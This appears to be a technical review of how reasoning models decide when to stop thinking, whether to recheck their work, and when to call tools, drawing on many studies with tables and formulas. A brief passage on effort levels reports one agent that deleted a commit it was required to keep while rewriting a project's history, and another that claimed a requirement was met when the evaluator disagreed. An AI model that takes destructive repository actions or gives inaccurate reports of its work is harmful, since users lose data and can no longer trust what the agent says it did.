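Very different processes can produce the same correlation. A program that adds numbers digit by digit takes more steps for longer numbers, so its step count would also correlate with human time. The length of a model's output would too, even if the model had only learned how long solutions to each kind of problem usually are. Experiments that change the difficulty, such as Davidson's, show that harder choices cause people to take longer and models to generate more text, but not that either stops when the evidence reaches a threshold.

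The correlation also doesn't show whether a model thinks longer because a problem is difficult or because the model is being cautious, and it doesn't show that the model thinks for the right amount of time. Even if two thirds of the thinking on every problem came after the model could have stopped, thinking length could still correlate perfectly with human time.

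## When thinking stops, and whether it stops too late or too soon

To judge whether a model stops thinking at the right time, researchers need to compare the answer it would give if it stopped at a given point with the answer it would give if it continued from there. Two common measurements, forecasts of the final answer and curves of accuracy against length, each leave out part of this comparison.

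### Stop now or continue

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, define two probabilities at each point in a run. C is the chance that a forced answer at that point is correct, and F is the chance that the model's eventual answer will be correct. Then

value of continuing = F − C − cost of the extra thinking

Suppose C is 45%, F is 50%, and the penalty for the remaining thinking is equivalent to three points of accuracy. The value of continuing is two points, so the model should continue. If the penalty is eight points, the value is −3 points and the model should stop, even though continuing would make a correct answer more likely.

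Researchers often train probes to predict whether a run will end with the correct answer. These probes don't estimate whether an answer forced now would be correct, which also matters in deciding when to stop. Suppose two runs each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but a forced answer now would be correct 75% of the time in one and 25% in the other. Stopping now would raise the chance of a correct answer by 25 percentage points in the first run and lower it by 25 in the second. Even a perfect estimate of the chance of ending correctly is 50% for both, so it doesn't show which run to stop.

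Following the forecast over time doesn't help either. If you knew that a forecast of 50% would fall to 40% on average after the next paragraph, an accurate forecast would already be 40%. An accurate F therefore has no predictable trend, whether further thinking helps or harms. C can have a predictable trend, and Zhou and colleagues prove that the gap between F and C equals the total change still expected in C.

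### Why accuracy falls among long runs

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes accuracy as often rising and then falling as thinking gets longer. But many curves showing this pattern count only the runs still going at each length, so they can fall even if no answer gets worse.

If three of four runs have the right answer, accuracy is 75%. If two of the correct runs then finish, one right and one wrong remain, so accuracy among the remaining runs drops to 50%, although no answer has changed. This survivor effect occurs because runs on easy problems tend to finish early and correctly, so the runs that last longest are mostly on hard problems.

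Zhou and colleagues separate the two causes by following the same runs over time:

change in accuracy = change in the answers of the runs that remain + change from other runs finishing

In the example, the first term is 0 and the second is −25 points. The researchers applied this formula to six small reasoning models, taking a forced answer every 512 tokens. R1-1.5B is a smaller relative of R1-7B, and OlympiadBench is a set of olympiad problems. The table gives some of the changes between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, in percentage points, except that the last row covers 4,096 to 16,384 tokens:

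| Model and test | Accuracy among unfinished runs | From changed answers | From runs finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B, MATH-500 | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-7B, MATH-500 | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| Phi-4-mini, MATH-500 | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MATH-500 | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| R1-1.5B, OlympiadBench | −4.4 | +7.3 | −11.7 |
| R1-1.5B, MATH-500, longer runs | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

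The remaining runs' answers improved on average in every row, though the last row's gain could be due to chance. Stopping all the R1-7B runs at 2,048 tokens would have made many of them miss a correct answer. The gains shrink with time, and the R1-1.5B runs that lasted to 4,096 tokens showed no measurable gain over the final 512.

A curve that keeps finished runs in the average, with their final answers, avoids the survivor effect.

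### How often a model loses a right answer

An average improvement can hide losses in individual runs. To look for them, Zhou and colleagues took the first checkpoint within 2,048 tokens at which each R1-1.5B run had a correct forced answer. They chose these 379 checkpoints without regard to how the runs ended, and generated four new continuations from each. Of the continuations, 96.4% ended correctly, so continuing instead of stopping there lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2).

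The losses were concentrated in a few problems. All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the 379 points, and two or more lost it at only 13. In a larger set of eight runs on each of 367 problems, 100 runs lost an early right answer, and ten problems accounted for 40% of those runs. Another 249 runs had no correct answer at any checkpoint in the first 2,048 tokens but still ended correctly.

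Some of the lost answers were probably unreliable to begin with. In an earlier test, the researchers randomly sampled 16 forced answers from each of the 12 points whose original runs had ended in a wrong answer, and only 80% were correct.

They also tried to make the model abandon a right answer. At 90 of the points, they inserted a sentence into the thinking saying that an error had been found and giving a wrong answer as the correct one. When the model was forced to answer immediately afterwards, only 32.2% of its answers were correct, and 64.4% repeated the inserted answer. But when it continued thinking, its final answer was correct 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. C had fallen sharply while F had hardly changed, so this was a very bad moment to stop. Neither a rule based only on the current answer nor a forecast of the final answer alone would detect this.

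The researchers also calculated what perfect stopping would achieve, using a hypothetical rule that knows the correct answer and stops each run at its best checkpoint. Accuracy would rise by 1.8 points for R1-1.5B and 2.5 for R1-7B, with 39% fewer tokens. Each gain comes from two runs, out of 110 and 80 respectively, so the exact figures are uncertain. On these problems, early stopping seems to reduce token use much more than it improves accuracy.

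### Measuring from the best point

The truncation study by Guan and colleagues seems to show much more harm, with 64.3% of thinking coming after a run's best point and an average loss of 9.03 points from there. Its models have 4 to 32 billion parameters, and each answered 963 questions 16 times. The researchers cut each run about every 256 tokens. The results varied greatly between tests:

| Test | Thinking after the best point | Loss from the best point | Accuracy without thinking |
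|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 | 57.2% | 4.88 points | 13.1% |
| MATH-500 | 78.8% | 1.83 points | 69.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 61.4% | 16.98 points | 37.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.42 points | 25.8% |

On MATH-500, which both studies used, the 1.83-point loss that Guan and colleagues found is similar to the gain that Zhou and colleagues found from perfect stopping. Guan and colleagues' larger average loss comes mostly from science and programming questions, which Zhou and colleagues didn't test.

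Part of the loss is measurement error, since the best-looking cut is partly lucky. Guan and colleagues checked this by recalculating the loss with fewer answers per cut:

| Forced answers per cut | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from the best point | 11.07 | 9.87 | 9.34 | 9.03 |

The loss was still falling at 16 answers per cut. All four figures closely fit the formula 7.0 + 8.2/√n, where n is the number of answers. If that pattern continued, the loss would approach about seven points, so roughly two of the nine points would come from choosing the maximum of noisy estimates. This is an extrapolation, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

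The error is largest where the model is unsure. An average GPQA run has about 23 cuts. If the true chance of a correct answer were 50% at every cut, the highest-scoring cut would still average about 74%, an apparent loss of 24 points. If the true chance were 95% at every cut, the apparent loss could not exceed about five points. Models are surer of their answers on MATH-500 than on GPQA, so noise probably explains some of the difference between the two tests.

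Choosing the best stopping point in hindsight also exaggerates the loss from thinking too long, even with perfect measurement. Suppose every run starts with a 50% chance of a correct forced answer, and further thinking raises this to 75% in half the runs and lowers it to 25% in the other half. Continuing doesn't change the average accuracy. But the runs that improve are best at the end and show no loss, while the others are best at the start and show a loss of 25 percentage points. The average loss is 12.5 percentage points, and nobody could recover any of it without knowing in advance which way a run would go. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem in their test of the 379 points because they chose the points without looking at what came next.

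The share of thinking that comes after the best stopping point also needs careful interpretation. Guan and colleagues allow up to 4,096 tokens for each forced answer, so a model can do some of its working there, but their token count excludes the answer. Zhou and colleagues allow only 48 tokens, which leaves little room for working.

Long thinking may still do real harm on science questions or in other fields. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on theory-of-mind tasks, which ask what a character in a story knows or believes. Models failed more often when they thought for longer, and limiting their thinking tokens reduced the problem. A survivor effect could explain why long thinking was linked to failure, but not why the limit helped, because the limit changed what the models did.

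Both stopping studies used only models with openly available weights, most of them small. To force an answer, researchers have to end the thinking themselves, and some commercial services don't show the thinking. The results may not carry over to the largest current models. Among three R1-family models in Guan and colleagues' study, the loss fell as model size increased, from 13.4 points at 7 billion parameters to 9.5 at 14 billion and 8.9 at 32 billion.

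### What perfect control could achieve

Guan and colleagues also used their measurements to compare three ways of limiting thinking. Routing decides for each question whether the model thinks in full or not at all. A fixed budget sets a token cap for each question before the model starts. Early exit decides separately for each run, while the model is thinking. For every total number of tokens, the researchers calculated the highest accuracy that each method could reach if it knew the results of all the forced answers. They call the resulting curve a frontier. Full thinking scored 72.3%:

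| Method | Token allowance needed to match full thinking | Highest accuracy | Token allowance needed for the highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 71.4% | 73% | 94.2% |
| Fixed budget | 35.0% | 76% | 87.2% |
| Early exit | 14.2% | 81% | 58.6% |

The order follows from the definitions, so only the size of the gaps is empirical. A fixed budget can reproduce any routing decision because it can be zero or large enough for the whole run. Early exit can reproduce any fixed budget.

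The figure for early exit is also the one that noise and hindsight inflate most. Its highest accuracy is the accuracy of full thinking plus the nine-point loss. A fixed budget has to suit all 16 runs on a question, so each choice rests on 256 forced answers instead of 16, which makes its gain of about four points more reliable. But the share of thinking after the best point differed by 20 percentage points between two typical runs on the same question, so a single budget per question will be too short for some runs and too long for others.

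The researchers tested one published method of each type, and all three fell below their frontiers.

### How much of a correct answer's thinking was needed

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked only at runs that ended correctly. They divided each run into steps and found the earliest step after which the model would answer correctly if forced to answer. They counted all later steps as redundant, so a 40-step run that reaches this point after step 10 has a redundancy of 75%.

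Four models, including the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, were tested on grade-school and competition mathematics. Average redundancy was between 61% and 93%. In six of the eight combinations of model and test, at least half of the correct runs needed only their first step. When a different model, GPT-4o mini, answered from the same partial thinking, redundancy was 31% to 60%.

These figures are an upper estimate of the waste, because the first correct answer may be a lucky guess that the model drops and later finds again. The study excludes runs that end in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often stopping after the same number of steps would have cut off a run that needed more. On easy problems, the first step may be enough because the model can solve the problem without thinking. Redundancy fell from 73% on the easiest of five levels of competition problems to 46% on the hardest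 for R1-7B, and from 95% to 85% for QwQ-32B.

Zhai and colleagues also sorted each model's runs on MATH-500 into ten groups by length, this time including wrong answers. Accuracy in some of the groups was:

| Model | Shortest | Third | Sixth | Ninth | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 93.3% | 84.4% | 62.2% | 44.4% |
| R1-7B | 84.4% | 91.1% | 68.9% | 51.1% | 24.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 80.0% | 73.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
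| Qwen3-30B | 93.3% | 88.9% | 75.6% | 68.9% | 84.4% |

A very long run is a strong sign of failure for DeepSeek-R1 and R1-7B, but a much weaker one for QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the first two models write more when they are struggling, while the other two habitually write at length.

Token caps may explain part of the difference, because a run that a cap cuts short usually counts as wrong. The stated cap was 8,192 tokens, but Qwen3-30B's longest group averaged 8,898 words, which would not fit, so the cap seems not to have applied equally to all the models. Caps had a large effect in Zhou and colleagues' data. For R1-1.5B, accuracy fell by 9.1 points with every additional 512 tokens, but by only 2.4 points among runs that ended on their own.

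Zhai and colleagues also present a proof that rewarding only correctness makes endless thinking optimal, but the conclusion holds only if the solver can't tell when it has succeeded. In their model, a solver needs a certain number of successful steps, and each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability. Another attempt always adds a little to the chances of a solver that doesn't know whether it has enough successes. A solver that does know can stop as soon as it has enough, so it is always right and finishes in a finite time on average. For example, if it needs three successes and half of its attempts succeed, it takes six attempts on average.

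### Rules for stopping early

A practical early-exit rule doesn't know the correct answer, so it has to rely on signs such as whether the forced answer has stopped changing. Zhou and colleagues replayed several rules on recorded runs and charged 48 tokens for each forced answer:

| Rule | R1-1.5B: accuracy | Tokens | R1-7B: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 77.3% | 2,808 | 77.5% | 3,015 |
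| Perfect stopping | 79.1% | 1,713 | 80.0% | 1,836 |
| Learned alarm | 74.5% | 2,624 | 73.8% | 2,767 |
| Majority vote over all checkpoints | 71.8% | 3,087 | 65.0% | 3,315 |
| Stop when two answers in a row agree | 65.5% | 1,625 | 61.3% | 1,535 |

Stopping when two answers agree used slightly fewer tokens than perfect stopping but lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points. Lorup's similar rule, which waited for three matching answers, also lowered accuracy. A model often repeats a wrong answer for a while before it finds the right one. The learned alarm, the researchers' own method, is a small network that predicts when the current answer is getting worse, but it did no better than the rest. None of the 44 practical versions they tried on R1-1.5B improved accuracy while using fewer tokens.

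An early-exit rule can still be worthwhile if the user accepts a small loss of accuracy. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) limited the share of questions that full thinking gets right and early exit gets wrong. They compared learned stopping rules with a single token budget for all questions, using a statistical test to select only settings that met the limit. With a 5% limit, the learned rule saved 10 to 17 percentage points more tokens than the single budget on mathematics with Qwen3 models. Accuracy was 2.4 to 2.9 points below full thinking.

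Neither type of rule always used less compute across the four models and five tests. In 8 of 15 settings, which type used less changed with the limit. The result also depended on how much compute each forced answer took, since a learned rule may need many of them in each run while a fixed budget needs at most one.

For agents, a stopping rule can depend on the next action instead of the answer. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, trained a probe on R1-7B to detect when the model's next action will no longer change. The software checks the probe every 16 tokens and ends the thinking once the score is high enough. A stable action can still be wrong, so if the model gives its chosen action a low probability, a larger model decides instead.

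Stopping the small model's thinking early cut thinking by 43% to 65% on programming, question answering and simulated household robot tasks, compared with a version that could also call the larger model but always thought in full. The researchers chose the settings so that, with 90% probability, the average score stays above a chosen minimum and the larger model handles no more than 70% of steps. This guarantee applies only to tasks like those used to choose the settings. The researchers also found that if the small model keeps thinking after its choice of action has settled, it can become more confident in a bad action and then fail to call the larger model.

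A related problem is deciding when to stop sampling complete answers and submit the most common one. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, note that if only two answers are possible, the best rule is to stop once one leads by a fixed number of samples, as in the test of the biased coin. They prove that when more answers are possible, a rule needs to track little more than the counts of the two most common ones.

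### Switching ideas too soon

Experiments that cut runs short can show that a model stopped too late, but not that it stopped too soon. They also treat continuing as a single option, although a model that continues can either develop its current idea or start another, and the result depends on which it does. A model may think for a long time and still underthink if it never works long enough on any one idea.

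Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, split the thinking of DeepSeek-R1 and an early version of QwQ-32B at each point where the model changed its approach, which it often signalled with a word such as "alternatively". In one geometry problem, QwQ first correctly recognised that two equations described ellipses. It dropped this idea after 411 tokens, tried 24 others over the next 7,270, and then guessed.

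To find out how often this happens, the researchers showed two other models each abandoned idea along with the correct answer and asked whether the idea could lead to that answer. By this test, over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one promising idea.

That figure is probably too high. In a check on 90 cases, the two models wrongly accepted about 18% of the bad ideas. If such errors are independent, a response with six bad ideas has a 70% chance of containing at least one that the models accept by mistake. Frequent switching may also result from difficulty, since a model with no good idea will try many.

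A better test is to make the model switch less and see whether it solves more problems. For the first few hundred tokens of each new idea, Wang and colleagues lowered the probability of words that signal a switch, and they reported higher accuracy. *SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated this on four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose by only 0.05 to 1.75 points, and the number of tokens hardly changed.

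Peng and colleagues argue that a model should switch less only when its current idea is good. They took ideas the model had abandoned and had it continue from each one without switching. If it reached the correct answer, they trained the model to prefer that continuation to what it had originally written. The table shows changes averaged over three mathematics tests and one programming test. For comparison, it includes a method that suppresses words such as "wait" throughout the thinking:

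| Model | Trained to persist: accuracy | Tokens | Words suppressed: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | +1.9 points | −30% | −3.0 points | −42% |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.0 points | −35% | +0.9 points | −22% |
| R1-14B | +2.3 points | −19% | −3.9 points | −26% |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.9 points | −20% | +0.8 points | −18% |

The trained models could still recover from bad starts. When given a wrong first idea and allowed to continue, the trained Qwen3-8B reached the correct answer 26.6% of the time, compared with 23.5% before training. R1-1.5B improved from 13.2% to 20.3%.

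Persistence may not fully explain the gains. The preferred continuations were usually much shorter than the originals, so the training also favoured brevity. Most of Qwen3-8B's improvement came from programming, where accuracy rose by 11.4 points, but suppressing words alone raised it by 8.5. On the three mathematics tests, its accuracy rose by 0.1 to 2.5 points. Premature switching therefore seems to waste many tokens in these models. It probably prevents only a small number of correct answers, though this is less certain.

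## When a model checks its own work and what the checks find

When a model writes "wait" in its thinking, it may be about to try a new idea or recheck an earlier result. A recheck in the thinking relies only on the prompt, the text so far and what the model learned in training. If the model uses the wrong formula, it can get the same wrong number each time it recomputes the result. An agent can also check its work against outside evidence, for example by running a test or opening a file. The output of a test doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, though the model still chooses what to test and how to interpret the result.

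### What a check is worth

A check can repair a wrong answer, but it can also overturn a right one. Let p be the chance that the answer is right before the check, r the chance that the check finds and repairs an error, and o the chance that it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The check is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × r − p × o > cost of the check

with the cost expressed in points of accuracy. Suppose r is 40% and o is 2%. At an initial accuracy of 90%, the check repairs 4.0 points' worth of errors and overturns 1.8 points' worth of right answers, a net gain of 2.2. At 98% it repairs only 0.8 and overturns about 2.0, a net loss of 1.2. If the check is free, it breaks even at r/(r + o), or about 95%. If it costs the equivalent of one point, it breaks even at about 93%.

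Repeating the check doesn't get past this limit. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if r and o stay constant, accuracy converges to r/(r + o), whether it starts above or below that value. With the rates above, a model that starts at 90% reaches 92.2% after one check and 93.5% after two, while one that starts at 98% falls to 96.8% and then 96.2%. In practice, r probably falls with each round because the errors left after one check are harder to find.

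### Measured repair and overturning rates

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to revisit their answers without tools or feedback. Their counts for Claude Haiku 4.5 imply these rates:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired | Right answers overturned | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT (logical formulas) | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 100% |
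| BBEH (hard reasoning), open answers | 28.8% | 31.9% | 14% | 24% | 37% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% | 34% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% | 14% |

In a SAT problem, the model has to find true-or-false values that make a long formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check, because the model can substitute them and see whether each part of the formula holds. On Humanity's Last Exam, the model overturned most of its right answers and still scored slightly higher, because it had few right answers to begin with. Many of them were probably guesses, and a second guess is about as likely to be right as the first. The changes in the last two rows could be due to chance.

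Two other language models rated how easily a solver can verify an answer to each BBEH task, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from checking. Codenames, a game where the player gives a one-word clue to several target words, has no single right answer to preserve. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

Older models did worse. In *MatSciBench* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), five non-thinking models reviewed their answers to college-level materials science questions. They made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In about 70% of the cases that got worse, the model wrongly identified a problem in a correct answer. The net loss was larger on easy questions (2.6%) than on hard ones (1.1%), which fits the formula, because easy questions have more right answers to overturn. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a similar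 pattern on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. On the medium-difficulty questions, reflection helped when most of the model's sampled answers were wrong and often hurt when at least half were right.

### Most rechecks only confirm

These experiments add a check after a complete answer, but reasoning models also recheck intermediate results as they think. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what these rechecks achieve in *Self-Verification Dilemma*. They collected runs from four open models on four mathematics tests and had GPT-5 label each step. GPT-5 first identified the steps in which the model commented on its own reasoning, which often made up a third or more of all steps. It then separated rechecks from changes of approach and labeled each recheck as corrective or confirmatory.

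Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks were confirmatory. A recheck counted as corrective only if the model replaced a wrong result with a right one, so rechecks that missed an error or introduced a new one also counted as confirmatory. A person who labelled 1,000 of the reflective steps found 428 confirmatory rechecks and 54 corrective ones, and agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7% of all labels.

The share also depends on what counts as one check. For a later part of the study, GPT-5 labeled about 10,000 longer passages, each containing the start of a recheck and the surrounding text. Roughly 30% of the rechecks were labeled necessary, meaning that they found or corrected an error.

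Models don't seem to concentrate their rechecks where errors are most likely. The share of reflective steps was highest on MATH-500, the easier test, and rechecks made up a larger share of the reflection on easy tests than on hard ones.

Long and colleagues then suppressed rechecks. A small classifier detected when a model was starting one, and the software inserted a sentence such as "This result does not require further checking, let me proceed to the next step." In a selective version, the software looked up the 30 most similar passages from earlier runs and intervened only if more than 80% of those checks had been unnecessary. The table shows average changes over five mathematics tests:

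| Model | All rechecks suppressed: accuracy | Tokens | Selected rechecks suppressed: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.4 points | −11% | +0.5 points | −9% |
| R1-7B | −2.5 points | −11% | −0.9 points | −8% |
| QwQ-32B | −1.7 points | −13% | +0.6 points | −9% |

Suppressing every recheck lowered accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and test. Selective suppression had mixed effects, and its average gains were small enough to be due to chance. The paper's headline saving of up to 20.3% came from suppressing every recheck on MATH-500; selective suppression saved at most 16.8%.

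### Why a check that usually confirms can still pay

Rechecks can be worthwhile even though most of them confirm the earlier work. If a check takes 100 tokens and finds an error one time in ten, the model uses an average of 1,000 tokens for each error it finds. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the error would have led to a wrong answer.

In the suppression experiment, the three models used between 380 and 930 fewer tokens for each point of accuracy they lost without their rechecks. With a penalty of one point per 1,000 tokens, as in the earlier example, the rechecks were worthwhile in all three models, but with a penalty three times as large, they were not worthwhile in any of them. This estimate is rough because the inserted sentence didn't always stop the recheck, and because it described a possibly wrong result as fine.

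Checks made during the work seem more useful than checks of a finished answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to map how the steps in 1,260 pieces of reasoning depend on one another. Reasoning models checked intermediate steps an average of 19.1 times per run and the final answer 6.1 times. When a model explicitly corrected an intermediate step, the original was already right 64% of the time, but the replacement was right 84% of the time.

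The same analysis suggests why finding an error often changes nothing. About 80% of the wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. *FoE* (2026), however, finds that rechecks remove only a very small share of the errors in a model's thinking. Rechecks also become rarer and shallower after the first complete solution.

### When an unreliable check still helps

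Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, prove that even a poor check can help if the model simply retries whatever it rejects. In their simplified task, a solution takes n steps. Each attempted step is right with probability μ, and accepting a single wrong step makes the final answer wrong. The model rejects a right step with probability e₋ and accepts a wrong one with probability e₊. An accepted step is then right with probability

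μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊]

This is higher than μ exactly when e₋ + e₊ is below 1, which means that the model accepts right steps more often than wrong ones. The average number of attempts is n divided by the expression in square brackets. For a ten-step problem with μ = 95%, the formulas give:

| Right steps rejected (e₋) | Wrong steps accepted (e₊) | Correct final answers | Average attempts |
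|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | No checking | 60% | 10 |
| 10% | 50% | 75% | 11 |
| 60% | 30% | 68% | 25 |
| 60% | 50% | 53% | 25 |

A check that misses half of all errors still raises accuracy by 15 points with little extra computation. The check in the third row also helps, but it rejects so many right steps that the model has to make two and a half times as many attempts. In the last row, the two error rates add up to more than 1, and accuracy falls.

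Unlike the formula for a single check, the theorem has no break-even accuracy. In the single-check formula, a model with a fixed overturning rate of 2% loses 2% of its right answers, however accurate it is. In the theorem, a false alarm only leads to another attempt, and a model that is right 98% of the time will usually get that attempt right too.

The theorem assumes unlimited attempts and the same error rates at every step, even after a rejection. In practice, a rejection is often a sign that the model finds that part of the problem hard, so the next attempt is also more likely to fail. Yu and colleagues show that the limit on false rejections is then stricter. The model must also find the step that went wrong. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), a related theory paper, tested this ability by planting one error in chains of arithmetic and equation solving. A small Qwen model located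 the exact step in a fair share of cases and sometimes picked a later step.

Yu and colleagues tested their theory on tiny models (1 to 16 million parameters) that learned multiplication and Sudoku. Checking generally improved accuracy if the model didn't reject too many correct steps. Letting the model go back several steps helped in Sudoku, where a wrong board often breaks a visible rule, but not in multiplication, where finding an error means redoing the calculation.

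Training the tiny models with reinforcement learning to give correct answers did not make them better at checking. They rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones. Rejecting correct steps uses up the limited attempts allowed in training, so the reward favours lenient checking. If large models learn the same bias, it could help explain why so many of their rechecks confirm their earlier work, but nobody has shown this.

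### Tests that agents write for themselves

Running code gives a model evidence that its own reasoning can't supply. Coding agents often write new tests while they fix a problem. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether these tests help. It compared six models on 500 real software problems. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote test files for 97.6% of the problems and solved 63.4%, while GPT-5.2 wrote them for 2.4% and solved 71.8%. This comparison is weak evidence of whether the tests help, because the models differ in many other ways.

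The researchers therefore changed the instructions and ran four of the models again on the same problems:

| Model | New instruction | Problems solved | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a new test | 359 → 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a new test | 371 → 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 317 → 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Write no new tests | 300 → 291 | −33% |

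None of the changes in the number of problems solved is statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 27 problems it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved, which may be ordinary variation between runs. The results don't show that the tests are useless, because they are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points for Kimi K2 Thinking. Agents that wrote no new test files could also run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code.

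In the new test files, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 statements per solved problem that printed a value and only 5 that compared a value with a requirement. The model has to judge whether a printed value is right, so the check still depends partly on the model's reasoning.

### More effort brings more checks

Sun and colleagues measured how checking changes with the effort setting. They used Claude Sonnet 5 to label the steps in agents' runs, then counted three kinds: planning a check, running a command to carry it out, and confirming that a result matched expectations. They compared each model's lowest and highest named effort levels with thinking switched on.

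On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out in a command-line terminal, Claude Sonnet 5's average number of checks rose from 6.6 at low effort to 12.3 at high effort on tasks it passed at both levels. On tasks it failed at both, the average rose only from 4.3 to 5.5. The model therefore added most of its extra checks on tasks it already passed at low effort. One possible reason is that a failing agent often has no working result to check. On a set of repository-level programming tasks, all eight models checked more at high effort, both on tasks they passed at both levels and on tasks they failed at both.

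These groups include only tasks with the same result at both levels, so they can't show how often an extra check turns a failure into a success.

Two of the runs show that an agent can check its work thoroughly and still fail. On the dna-insert task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the outside evaluator did not accept that requirement and failed the run. The low-effort run passed. On sanitize-git-repo, GLM-5.2 did more checking at maximum effort but also rewrote the project's history, which deleted a commit (a saved version of the project) that the evaluator required it to keep. The lower-effort run kept the commit and passed. Repeating the same checks would not have caught either mistake, because the agents were not testing what the evaluator tested.

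## When a model calls a tool

A model can call a tool to run a test, search the web, do a calculation or look up a record. The call can supply information the model couldn't work out by thinking, such as today's exchange rate. It can also return what the model already knows, or mislead it.

### Need, utility and affordability

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, divide the decision into three parts. Need is whether the model can do the task well enough alone, utility is how much the tool improves the result, and affordability is whether the improvement is worth the price. To measure them, the researchers run each task with and without the tool and score both results from 0 to 1:

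utility = score with the tool − score without it

A task needs the tool if the model would score below an acceptable level without it. A call is worth making if its benefit outweighs the resources it uses. If the model may make only K calls, it should use them on the K tasks with the largest positive benefit.

One test asks for the square of a long number, such as 4,834,314,033,913. Qwen3-30B-A3B got 1% of these problems right without a calculator and all of them with one. Even with a penalty equivalent to five points of accuracy for each call, using the calculator would gain about 94 points on average.

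In another test, the model writes a paragraph about a named thing, in one case "Sky Blue". Without a search, gpt-oss-120b described the colour, and all its factual claims were correct. With a search, it read pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and wrote mostly about the club, with only 58% of its claims correct. The utility of the search was −0.42, so it would have been a mistake even if it had used no resources.

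A tool can also fail to help a model that needs it. The small model Llama-3.2-3B got none of the squares of long numbers right, with or without the calculator. On word problems with large numbers, the calculator lowered its accuracy from 18% to 2%.

### The model's choice and the best choice

Wu and colleagues tested seven models without the tool, with a compulsory call, and with a free choice. They also calculated the best score possible for someone who knew both results in advance and picked the better one for each question. The table shows scores on 500 requests for a paragraph, with the share of questions searched in brackets:

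| Model | Never search | Always search | Model's own choice | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

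No model in the table did better when it chose whether to search than when it always searched. Qwen3-30B-A3B searched about as often as it should have, but often on the wrong questions. GPT-5.5 searched on about 160 of the 500 questions and gained nothing on average. The reported costs for its run are $0.94 and $5.80, apparently for the searches alone and for the whole run.

The best choice is an upper limit that no model could reach in practice. As with stopping points chosen in hindsight, part of its lead comes from luck. Luck matters most for GPT-5.5, because the researchers sampled its answers with more randomness than the other models' answers.

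Search helped gpt-oss-120b mainly where the model was weak. It improved 44% of the 350 answers that scored low or middling without it, and worsened 32% of the 150 that scored high. Some of this would happen even if search only added noise, because scores near the top have little room to rise.

The calculator was rarely useful on the word problems. For six of the seven models, it would have been best to use it on only 4% to 8% of the problems, but the models used it on between 5% and 94%. On short factual questions, requiring GPT-5.5 to search lowered its accuracy from 65% to 57%. When it could choose whether to search, it did so on about half of the questions and scored 66%.

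The models also handled limited budgets poorly. In one experiment, the prompt stated the price of a search, the total budget and the number of searches left. Most models searched less as the price rose but still overspent. When the models had to work out for themselves how many searches were left, none kept its searches under control.

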